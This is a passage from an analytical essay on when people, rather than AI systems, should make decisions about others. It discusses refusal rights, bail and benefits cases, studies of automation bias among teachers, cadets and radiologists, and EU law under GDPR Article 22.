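Paris calls refusal a right and hopes people will exercise it together, through labour organisations, community groups and technology cooperatives. She doesn't say who would have to respect this right. If it only means that nobody may force people to use a chatbot at home, most people already have it. A right not to be subject to AI would protect people much more, because an employer or a public office would have to offer an alternative.

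The argument for such a right is about consent. When a benefits office puts an AI system between people and money they need to live on, using the system doesn't show that they agree to it. They can agree freely only if they can say no and still have a reasonable chance of getting the money. European data protection law already contains a limited right to a human decision, but a person may want to keep AI out of the process from the start.

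An employer that offered applicants a route without AI would have to tell them about the AI screening before they applied, since they can't decline something they don't know about. The other route would have to be easy to find and work with a screen reader. Imteyaz and colleagues similarly ask for a human contact whom applicants can reach without excessive effort. The person reviewing these applications would need the authority to invite someone to an interview, and would have to read each application without seeing the software's score. Applicants who choose this route should get an answer about as quickly as everyone else, and the employer shouldn't hold the choice against them.

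Letting job applicants opt out of AI screening costs the employer money, and the amount depends on how many do. If 1,000 people apply and 5% opt out, a recruiter who spends ten minutes on each of those applications needs a little over eight hours. If half opt out, the recruiter needs 83 hours, and the employer loses much of the benefit of the software. A right to refuse is therefore cheap while few people use it, but those few stand out, and an employer may suspect they have something to hide.

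Refusing AI isn't always worth what a person gives up. If an AI system reads scans more accurately than the available doctors, a patient who refuses it may get worse care. An adult can reasonably make that choice for themselves, but it's harder to justify a parent making it for a child. Individuals can't opt out of some other effects of AI, such as higher electricity prices, so people who object to those have to act through a town or a state.

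### How the Amish decide

The Amish, a Christian group of roughly 400,000 people in North America, use quite a lot of technology despite their reputation for rejecting it. The sociologist Donald Kraybill described how they choose what to use in *The Riddle of Amish Culture* (1989), a study of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania. Each church district has a few dozen families and its own largely unwritten rules, which members reaffirm twice a year before communion. When a new tool appears, members ask what it would do to the family and the community.

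Around 1910 the Lancaster Amish decided against telephones in the home, partly because people who could gossip by phone might visit one another less. Later they allowed neighbours to share a telephone in a shed outdoors, so a farmer could call a vet but a ringing phone wouldn't interrupt dinner. Similarly, members may ride in cars but not own them. In the 1960s, when dairies began to insist on refrigerated milk tanks, the bishops accepted the tanks but had farmers cool them with diesel engines instead of grid power, and refused to let the dairies collect milk on Sundays.

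Each member loses less by refusing because the whole district decides. A single family without a telephone would miss news and invitations, but if none of the neighbours has one at home, they all have to come round in person. The artists who left the internet didn't have this advantage, because most of their audience stayed there.

Other conditions help keep the rules in place. The Amish join the church as adults and promise to follow its rules, and the community may shun a member who breaks that promise. Many work on family farms or in small Amish businesses, where no outside employer can make them use a tool. They run most of their own schools, and in 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled that they could take their children out of school after the eighth grade. They also rely on outsiders who have made other choices, hiring some as drivers and going to ordinary hospitals. Most of their children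 choose to join, but those who want a different life usually have to leave, and some lose close ties with their families.

Few other communities could ask this much of their members, and many people wouldn't want them to. A school district can reproduce part of the arrangement during the school day, since a pupil who has to write without a chatbot isn't at a disadvantage when classmates have to do the same. The blind job seekers had a weaker version in their networks of friends, who told one another about jobs and which tools worked with a screen reader, but had no say in how employers screened applications.

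## Why should a person decide if a machine decides as well?

Job applicants who want a person to read their application usually expect that person to be fairer than the software, or at least more willing to listen. That reason would disappear if the software became just as fair and just as good at spotting who could do the job. Many people who want to keep human judgement would still want it, so they need a reason that doesn't depend on people judging better than machines.

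### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote one of the first chatbots, ELIZA, in 1966, and was alarmed that users believed it was intelligent. Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, such as judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, even if computers could perform them. He conceded that computers might get some of these decisions right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, 2024, *Judging Computation*). According to Just Tech's summary of the same name, he distinguished deciding, which is computation that someone could program, from choosing, which takes judgement and draws on things nobody can calculate, such as emotion.

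John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, reviewed Weizenbaum's book harshly and couldn't see what was wrong with a computer psychotherapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, answered that lobotomies also "cure" certain mental disorders but do terrible harm. He wrote that a surgeon has to treat a patient partly as an object in order to cut, but that nobody should lead patients to see themselves that way, and he feared that computer therapy would. He also argued that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns, because a computer doesn't learn about the world as a human being does. He denied having set any limit on how intelligent a computer could become.

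Two arguments are combined here. One is that nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, so they shouldn't have tasks that need wisdom. That stops applying if somebody finds out how. The other is about how being treated by a machine affects people, and it could apply even to a perfect machine. But it is a prediction about how patients will feel, and some feel the opposite. The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, mentions users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged.

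### Reckoning and judgement

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished reckoning from judgement. Computers are very good at reckoning, which includes calculating and finding patterns. Judgement, in his sense, also requires a commitment to understanding the world correctly and acting responsibly in it. A program might label tumours on scans more accurately than any doctor without grasping that a scan belongs to a patient. A doctor who cares about the patient can notice when none of the labels fits.

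Smith thought the methods of his day weren't leading to machines with judgement, though he didn't claim that no machine could ever have it. He worried that people would mistake impressive reckoning for judgement. His argument for keeping people in charge therefore also depends on what machines lack.

In late 2026 AI models still lacked some of the judgement that work requires. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades them as it would grade a person. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level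 on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to tell which findings mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

Choosing the findings that matter is close to what judgement means here, so this is better evidence than another exam score. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, similarly complained that Astra could solve extremely hard problems but had trouble working out what the user wanted. But the October round of Epoch's test had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, all from one organisation with its own tastes. And two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

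The gap between people and machines may not last, either. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of 240 real freelance jobs that AI models complete as well as a professional. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Somebody who defends human decisions only because machines lack judgement may have to give up that defence within a few years.

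### What bad human decisions cost

Bail is a hard case for anyone who wants people to decide. A judge has to choose whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and New York law required judges to consider whether the defendant would come back to court. The judge has to predict this, and when the prediction is wrong, people who might safely have gone home sit in jail.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and three colleagues compared New York City's judges with a statistical model, using hundreds of thousands of cases from 2008 to 2013. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them, so the researchers relied on the fact that some judges release more people than others, even though they see similar defendants. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, and had the model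 jail the riskiest until it matched a stricter judge's jailing rate. Then they compared how many of the rest missed court with how many of the stricter judge's released defendants did. They estimated that the model could cut missed appearances by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed appearances.

Later work on the same city mostly supports the criticism of the judges, but does not support simply preferring the model. Ashesh Rambachan found that at least a fifth of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting who would fail to appear. David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull examined a similar model that had no information about race. Its recommendations would still have released white defendants about 8 percentage points more often than Black defendants who posed the same risk. In another study, the same three economists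 attributed about two-thirds of the racial gap in the judges' release rates to discrimination.

People are also inconsistent. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more discretion. Huq cites studies showing that the differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and nearly doubled in some places. A defendant who happened to get a harsh judge could face an extra six months in prison.

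One reply is that these comparisons score people on only part of their job. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, and that those who want to replace flawed human deciders overlook them. A judge might release a mother who is fairly likely to miss court because her children would otherwise go into care. By the model's measure, that would be a mistake if she didn't turn up. Kleinberg and colleagues knew about this problem and checked their results against several other aims, including preventing violent crime and reducing racial disparities, but nobody can check an aim that the records don't capture. The reply is fair for some cases, but it doesn't explain why one judge should be so much harsher than another with similar defendants.

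### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq goes further and asks whether anyone should have a right to a human decision at all. He is writing about decisions that the state makes in large numbers and bases on predictions, such as those about bail or welfare payments. People design and train the software for these decisions, so some people are always involved. A right to a human decision can therefore only mean that a person looks at the case after the machine has dealt with it.

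The obvious argument for a right to a human decision is a case like that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. She got the mistake corrected only because one conscientious official looked into the result. Huq replies that people whom the software correctly turned down can also appeal, and officials can't easily tell them from those it wrongly turned down. People with more money or education may be the most likely to appeal.

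Suppose a program refuses 1,000 applications, 50 of them wrongly, and everyone appeals. An official reverses 80% of the wrong refusals, but also 10% of the correct ones. The official corrects 40 mistakes and makes 95 new ones, so the number of mistakes rises from 50 to 105.

Huq would rather fix the data and the program, which helps everybody, than correct cases one by one. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* states his conclusion more broadly, as a right to better decisions from people or machines. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) also concludes that the existing European right has failed both to make decisions accurate and to protect dignity. He still wants the law to foster human agency in other ways.

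But the total number of errors can mislead, because leaving a family homeless is usually worse than housing a family that earns slightly too much. If each wrong refusal does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as each wrong approval, the appeals in the example are worth having even though they more than double the errors. Huq would answer that money is limited, so a wrong approval may take a home from another family in need. Whether appeals are worth having depends on the programme and on how good the officials are, and the answer could change as the software improves.

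Huq also limits his argument. He thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component, now or in the foreseeable future, and that these include much of what courts decide.

### Who answers for the decision?

The argument from responsibility is that a machine can't answer for what it does, so a person must decide. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that if a machine learns to behave in ways its makers couldn't foresee or control, it may be unfair to blame anybody for the result. He called this a "responsibility gap". A more accurate machine would make fewer mistakes, but it may still be unfair to blame anybody for the ones it did make.

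But somebody can answer for a decision without making it. A drug company answers for every pill it sells, though nobody there inspects each one. A law could make the head of a benefits office answer for every refusal its software issues, as long as that person had the power to change the software or switch it off. Under this arrangement, the victim of a mistake has no official who considered the case and can explain the outcome, though most people could accept that for a parking fine.

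Adding a person to each decision can make responsibility less clear. Nevada planned to have software read the transcript and evidence from an unemployment appeal and recommend a ruling for a human referee to check and sign. The aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025). A referee can hardly reread a hearing transcript in five minutes, so signing would make them answerable for reasoning they had no time to do. Experiments can test whether people in that position notice the software's mistakes.

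### Being right doesn't give anyone authority

Legitimacy is about who may exercise power over others. The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better than others doesn't entitle a person to rule. It doesn't entitle a machine to rule either. In a democracy, officials get their authority from laws and elections, and voters can remove the people at the top.

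A machine that applies a rule written by the legislature leaves policy largely under democratic control, but an incomplete rule leaves some policy choices to others. A bail model, for example, needs a cut-off, and setting one means choosing how many people to jail to prevent one missed court appearance. If the supplier's engineers choose it, unelected people have made public policy. Legislators could fix that by openly setting the cut-off themselves, and a machine could then handle the individual cases.

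Some people, such as the legal scholar T.R.S. Allan, want more than this. Allan holds that citizens owe the law loyalty only if they can take part as responsible equals when they are judged under it. Huq admits in a footnote that he may not have a complete response, but he isn't convinced that a legitimate state has to involve each person in its deliberations. Neither position depends on how accurate machines are, so more accurate machines won't settle the disagreement.

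Human officials also limit the state by being slow, expensive and sometimes unwilling. A government that needs hundreds of officials to evict 10,000 families has to pay them and persuade them to do it, but with good software it may need only a few. This concern grows as machines improve, because a government can make more decisions when each one is cheaper. Huq accepts that machines lower the cost of using state power, and that keeping people involved might usefully restrain the use of lethal drones. He doubts that an individual right to a human decision would restrain governments much, because people with little power seldom manage to use their rights together. That is a good reason to limit the government directly, for instance by requiring officials to approve every eviction whether or not the family asks.

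### A hearing from someone who could be in your place

People also say that respect requires a hearing from someone who can understand. If understanding means taking in what a person says and changing the decision when it is relevant, a machine might eventually do this well. Huq points out that people get little of this understanding from human officials in busy courts and welfare offices, where a powerful stranger may go through their failings in a few minutes and take a dislike to them. Some would find a machine less humiliating. Others may hope for mercy, but Huq replies that nobody has a right to mercy, because officials may, by definition, refuse it.

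In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy the people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement themselves. A judge who sends someone to prison could one day be a defendant, and knows what losing years of their life would mean. A machine could not be in that position however accurate it became, so this argument doesn't depend on machines understanding less than people do.

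The obvious weakness of this argument is that many judges share the position of the people they judge only in theory. A wealthy judge is very unlikely ever to be charged with sleeping in a doorway. The argument also covers fairly few decisions. It makes sense when a court condemns somebody, but it would be odd to insist that whoever calculates a tax refund must be able to imagine waiting for one. For decisions like that, respect may require only a right to challenge the result, which Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose in *The Right to Contest AI*.

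### Deciding for oneself

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people develop their judgement only by making choices, as they develop a muscle by using it. Even if software could reliably pick a better career for someone than they would pick themselves, they might still want to choose, because working out what they care about is part of living their own life. Writers similarly say that they write to work out what they think.

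This reason holds however good the software is, but it covers only decisions about one's own life. A judge can't ask defendants to spend longer in jail so that the judge stays in practice. An institution might have a better reason to keep its staff in practice, since somebody has to notice when the software goes wrong and take over. But staff could often practise on exercises or a sample of real cases instead of deciding everything.

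### Which decisions need a person?

The reasons that remain when machines are as good as people concern power over others and control of one's own life. They suggest two questions about any decision:

1. Is somebody using authority to take something important from a person who can't refuse?
2. Once the rules and predictions are in, does anyone still have to settle what matters in this particular case?

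If both answers are yes, a person should decide, even if the decisions are somewhat less accurate. If only the first is yes, as with a benefit that depends entirely on age and income, a machine can decide, as long as a named official is responsible for the decision and the applicant can challenge it. If the first answer is no, the people affected can choose whether to use a machine.

For a parole hearing, the answer to both questions is yes, because the board can keep someone in prison and a forecast can't settle what it should do. If a model gives a prisoner a 20% chance of committing another crime, the board still has to decide whether that is too high for someone who has served 25 years, and how much weight to give to what he has done in that time. People should make that decision and explain it to him. They should also have the forecast in front of them and give reasons for departing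 from it, because a stranger may be harmed if they guess wrong. The surviving reasons for having a person decide don't establish exactly how much accuracy is worth giving up, but it would be hard to defend a board whose releases led to far more violence than the model's would have.

A spam filter fails the first question. The user can usually look in the junk folder or change the settings, and most mistakes cause nothing worse than a late reply. Having a person check every message would also let a stranger read the user's mail. The answer would be different if a government made email providers silently delete messages it considered harmful, because officials would be using the filter to control what people read.

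## Do people who review AI decisions catch its mistakes?

A Nevada referee who signs a ruling drafted by software can protect the person appealing only by noticing when the draft is wrong. Referees who accept bad drafts may be showing automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence or their own judgement shows it is wrong. Those who reject good drafts may be showing algorithm aversion, the tendency to dismiss a machine's advice even when it is right.

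International declarations on military AI concentrate on automation bias (trusting a system too much), but algorithm aversion (trusting it too little) can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead.

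### How good does a reviewer have to be?

Suppose an AI decides 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. A reviewer corrects 40 of the 100 errors (40%) but wrongly overturns 45 of the 900 correct decisions (5%). The review costs money and leaves 895 decisions right, five fewer than before.

More generally, suppose the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overturns a share *w* of its right answers. Review changes the share of right answers by (1 − *p*)*c* − *pw*, so it helps only if *c* is more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times *w*. This means *c* must be more than nine times *w* when the AI is 90% accurate, and more than 99 times *w* when it is 99% accurate.

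| Accuracy of the AI | How many times *w* the correction rate *c* must exceed | Highest *w* at which review breaks even, if the reviewer corrects 40% of errors | The same, if the reviewer corrects every error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 10% | 25% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.4% | 11.1% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% | 1.0% |

A reviewer who ignores the AI and decides every case afresh improves accuracy only if they are more accurate than the AI. A less accurate reviewer can still improve on the AI, but only by leaving most of its decisions alone and stepping in mainly where it is wrong. That requires judging when to distrust the AI, which is a different skill from being good at the task.

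These sums treat all mistakes as equally bad, although some may do much more harm than others, as with the housing appeals. Even if we weighted mistakes by harm, we would still need to know how many errors reviewers catch and how many right answers they change to wrong ones. Many studies measure only one of these well.

### Do people defer to a machine more than to a person?

*Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers that tested whether people correct an AI less readily than a colleague. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. Some read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had. A checklist showed which of the pupil's five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. It was 8 for about half the teachers, which made the 5 too harsh,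 and 2 for the rest, which made the 5 too lenient. The teachers then gave their own marks.

When the 5 was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought it came from a colleague, and 1.58 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened that gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

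The harsh 5 was 3 points below the fair mark, so both groups removed roughly half of the error on average. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the AI label substantially reduced the likelihood of correction, but the experiment mainly measured how far teachers' marks were from the fair one, not how many teachers corrected the mark. Teachers left larger errors when the original mark was too lenient, nearly 2 points on average, regardless of who had supposedly given it. Perhaps they disliked taking marks away from a pupil.

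Goulas and colleagues think the teachers took strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the teachers rated the marker's competence after doing their own marking. The effect of the label was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. The differences between some of these groups are uncertain, but there is no sign that being comfortable with technology made teachers better at catching the AI's harsh mark.

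Kahn and colleagues found much less difference between advice from a machine and advice from a person. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, looked at images of aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They usually then received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in nine countries in 2022.

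In the easier trials with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer on that advice 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. These trials include the many in which the advice was right. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the study's statistical model puts the rates at 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. Neither group switched significantly more often on an AI's advice than on a human analyst's. But the cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had gone through extensive testing and training.

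Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the cadets better at judging when to trust the AI, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. In untimed practice rounds they got 77% right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to an adviser's, so some of what Kahn and colleagues count as automation bias may have been sensible. But the gap between the groups remained when they controlled for practice scores.

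The study also reports algorithm aversion in about 45% of trials for both groups. This figure counts every trial in which someone didn't switch after correct advice from the AI, and seems to include trials where their first answer was already right. Those people had no reason to switch, so the 45% is a poor measure of how many people distrusted the AI.

### Errors that reviewers can't easily see

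Some mistakes are much easier to catch than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 Americans to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants corrected 82% of errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted as a company's emissions.

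The same lack of understanding made people reject correct figures. In the table for BlackBerry, the AI's figure was right, but seeing this took some knowledge of how companies report emissions from the electricity they buy. Only 21% of participants handled it correctly. Participants spent about 55 seconds on a table whether the AI's suggestion was right or wrong.

Beck and colleagues also required half the participants to type in the right value whenever they rejected the AI's. These people made fewer corrections and let more errors through, which the International AI Safety Report (2026) cites among its evidence that people rely too much on automation. But they also wrongly changed fewer figures that were already right, so overall accuracy didn't fall. It was 68% with the typing and 66% without, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. This is the trade-off between *c*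 and *w*, and a study that counted only missed errors would have made the typing look harmful.

A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference, and neither did showing people three wrong suggestions at the start. Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the fewer than half who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

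Beck and colleagues scored each person on seven tables, four of which the AI got wrong. Accepting everything would have scored 43%, and the reviewers did much better than that. But they would probably have made a 95% accurate tool worse. Even someone who caught every error of such a tool would lower its accuracy by rejecting more than about one in 19 of its correct figures, and most of these reviewers rejected the correct BlackBerry figure.

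Discrimination is even harder to notice, because it may not be visible in any single case. If an AI recommends a man over a woman with a similar record, the recommendation may look reasonable, and only the pattern across many applicants shows that the AI favours men. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports a study of this by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

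A third of the professionals decided alone, a third had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from an AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them its preferences. They still followed its advice as often as the second group followed the fair AI's.

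The professionals followed AI recommendations in 55% of cases, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. Someone who picked one of two applicants by tossing a coin would match a recommendation about half the time. The professionals often disagreed with the AI, but they were no more suspicious of the biased one than of the fair one. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias, and professionals in both countries tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

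The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination. That is reasonable, but some of the professionals in its experiment may have noticed the bias and gone along with it. They were paid for picking good performers, not for being fair, and the biased AI fitted the applicants' past results better. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

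When a task has no single right answer, it is hard to say what counts as catching a mistake. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara gave a language model's suggestions to 350 people labelling texts on which reasonable people could disagree. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but did make them more confident in their work.

### Radiologists who overruled the software

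The best evidence for human review comes from hospitals. Researchers at Northwell Health, an American hospital group, looked at 32,501 scans for blood clots in the lungs, taken over 18 months. Software from the company Aidoc flagged scans that seemed to show a clot, and radiologists read the scans with its output available. The radiologists agreed with the software on 97.8% of scans, according to the trade magazine *Respiratory Therapy*, which covered the researchers' paper in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. Specialists in chest imaging settled the disagreements and found that the radiologists had been right in 88.7% of them.

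That works out at roughly 715 disagreements. The radiologists were right in about 634 of them and the software in about 81, so review added about 550 correct readings compared with using the software alone. Most of the corrections were serious, as the radiologists found 483 clots that the software had missed, 15% of all confirmed cases. They wrongly overruled the software on about one in 400 of the scans it had read correctly.

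AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reports on an earlier conference presentation of the data, in which the software was correct in 23% of its disagreements with the radiologists, about twice the share in the published paper. Even at that rate, the radiologists' review would have added nearly 400 correct readings.

The study can't show how often the radiologists made a mistake because they followed the software. If both missed a clot, they agreed, so the scan never went to the specialists. Any errors from automation bias would therefore be among the 97.8% of scans on which they agreed. The gain over the software alone is still real, because the software would have made any shared error without the radiologist too. To estimate the number of shared errors, the hospital would need specialists to reread a sample of the scans on which the radiologist and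 the software agreed.

When radiologists and software disagree, the radiologists aren't always more likely to be right. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* compares software with radiologists' reports on 3,316 patients, 717 of whom had clots. The reports missed clots in 60 of these patients, and the software missed them in 23. The radiologists also had slightly more false alarms. Which is more reliable seems to depend on the hospital and the software.

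How well people catch AI's mistakes may also change over time. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large American health system that introduced similar software between 2019 and 2022. The radiologists rejected 30% of its alarms in the first year, but 12% by the second. Perhaps they had learned that the alarms were usually right, or perhaps they had stopped checking so carefully. The data fit both explanations, because they show what the radiologists decided but mostly not whether the radiologists or the software were right. Death rates among the patients stayed about the same, which is reassuring, though many things besides a scan reading affect whether a patient survives.

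Radiologists also varied widely around the average, with some rejecting half of the software's alarms and others accepting almost all of them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also measured how often radiologists moved the cursor over an alarm to inspect it. Those who rarely did this and those who often did both agreed with 81% of alarms, while those in the middle agreed with 91%. Two radiologists can therefore have the same override rate even though one examines the alarms and the other largely ignores them.

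Ignoring good advice is a problem in radiology too. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, because they gave the predictions too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own. If a radiologist and an AI both suspect disease because of the same shadow on an X-ray, they have only one piece of evidence. Seeing information about the patient that the AI lacked did make the radiologists more accurate.

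Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* describes breast screening research in which radiologists were up to three times as likely to trust a human opinion as an AI's, although the AI detected more cancers.

### When does a team beat its better member?

Radiologists and software can read lung scans better together than either can alone. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, which covers three hospitals, the software made 43 errors, radiologists working alone made 29, and radiologists with the software made 7. The software's errors were mostly false alarms (36 of 43), while most of the radiologists' errors were missed clots (17 of 29). An alarm points to a place on the scan, so a radiologist can look there and see that the "clot" is a lymph node. The software also draws attention to real clots that a tired radiologist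 might miss.

In most teams of people and AI, the people don't catch the AI's mistakes well. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, the teams did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes a large body of work in which teams did worse than the AI alone, perhaps because people couldn't tell when it was wrong.

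The meta-analysis found that human-AI teams tended to outperform both the person and the AI when the person was better at the task, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds from photographs, people got 81% right, the AI 73%, and the team 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73%, and the team 69%. A likely reason is that people who were good at identifying birds could also tell when the AI was wrong, while people who could barely recognise a fake review had no good way of knowing when to overrule it.

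Teams lost accuracy mainly when making decisions. They did significantly better at creating things such as text and images, but relatively few of the experiments tested this. The experiments were all published between 2020 and mid-2023, so the AI in them was much weaker than today's. If AI has since overtaken people at more tasks, adding a reviewer may now make the result worse in more cases.

Whether that matters depends on the alternative. If a hospital could safely let software read a certain kind of scan by itself, it should compare the team with the software alone. But if a parole board has to decide for itself, the useful comparison is between its decisions with and without a forecast. In the meta-analysis, people did better on average with the machine's advice than without it.

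### From experiments to working life

Experimenters usually know the right answers, so they can count both the errors people miss and the right answers people change to wrong ones. They can also find out what causes a difference. Goulas and colleagues assigned teachers to the two labels at random, so the 22% is very likely due to the label and not to the kind of teacher who trusts AI. These experiments don't measure how often teachers miss errors in real schools.

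Laboratory studies can overstate how alert reviewers are, because experimenters plant so many mistakes. The AI was wrong in four of the seven tables Beck and colleagues used, and many real systems are wrong far less often. A review of earlier research, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A reviewer who has seen software get 500 cases right in a row may barely check the next one.

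They can also make reviewers look more careless than they are, because the participants have little at stake. Beck and colleagues paid people £1.95 for the task, and their mistakes harmed nobody. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Several of the nine had online workers with no knowledge of the subject or stake in it judge questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks suited to their work, and a few other studies of that kind found only weak evidence of it.

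DHInsights describes experiments led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas in which doctors were no better than lay people at noticing that an AI had classified patients wrongly. Even when a treatment did nothing, the doctors failed to see this from the patients' results.

The Greek teachers were professionals too, but each marked a single exercise by a fictional pupil, with a list of the correct answers beside it. This isolates deference to the AI well, because nobody could have missed the error for lack of skill. A teacher marking sixty essays to a deadline has no such list and would first have to find the mistake. Goulas and colleagues don't know whether teachers would defer to the AI more or less in those conditions. Tired teachers with ambiguous work might rely on it more, or the ambiguity might make them trust their own judgement.

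## What makes human review of AI decisions more than a formality?

European law often requires a person to take part in a decision, whether or not that person is good at catching a machine's mistakes. The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

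A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to give their side, contest the result and have a human intervene.

### When is a score a decision?

The word "solely" seems to let a company easily avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the software recommends. The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan.

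A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what it had based the information on. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, nobody would have to explain the score to OQ, because SCHUFA would have no duty to and the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The ruling makes this kind of scoring unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, and the court left the German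 judges to check whether German law provided one.

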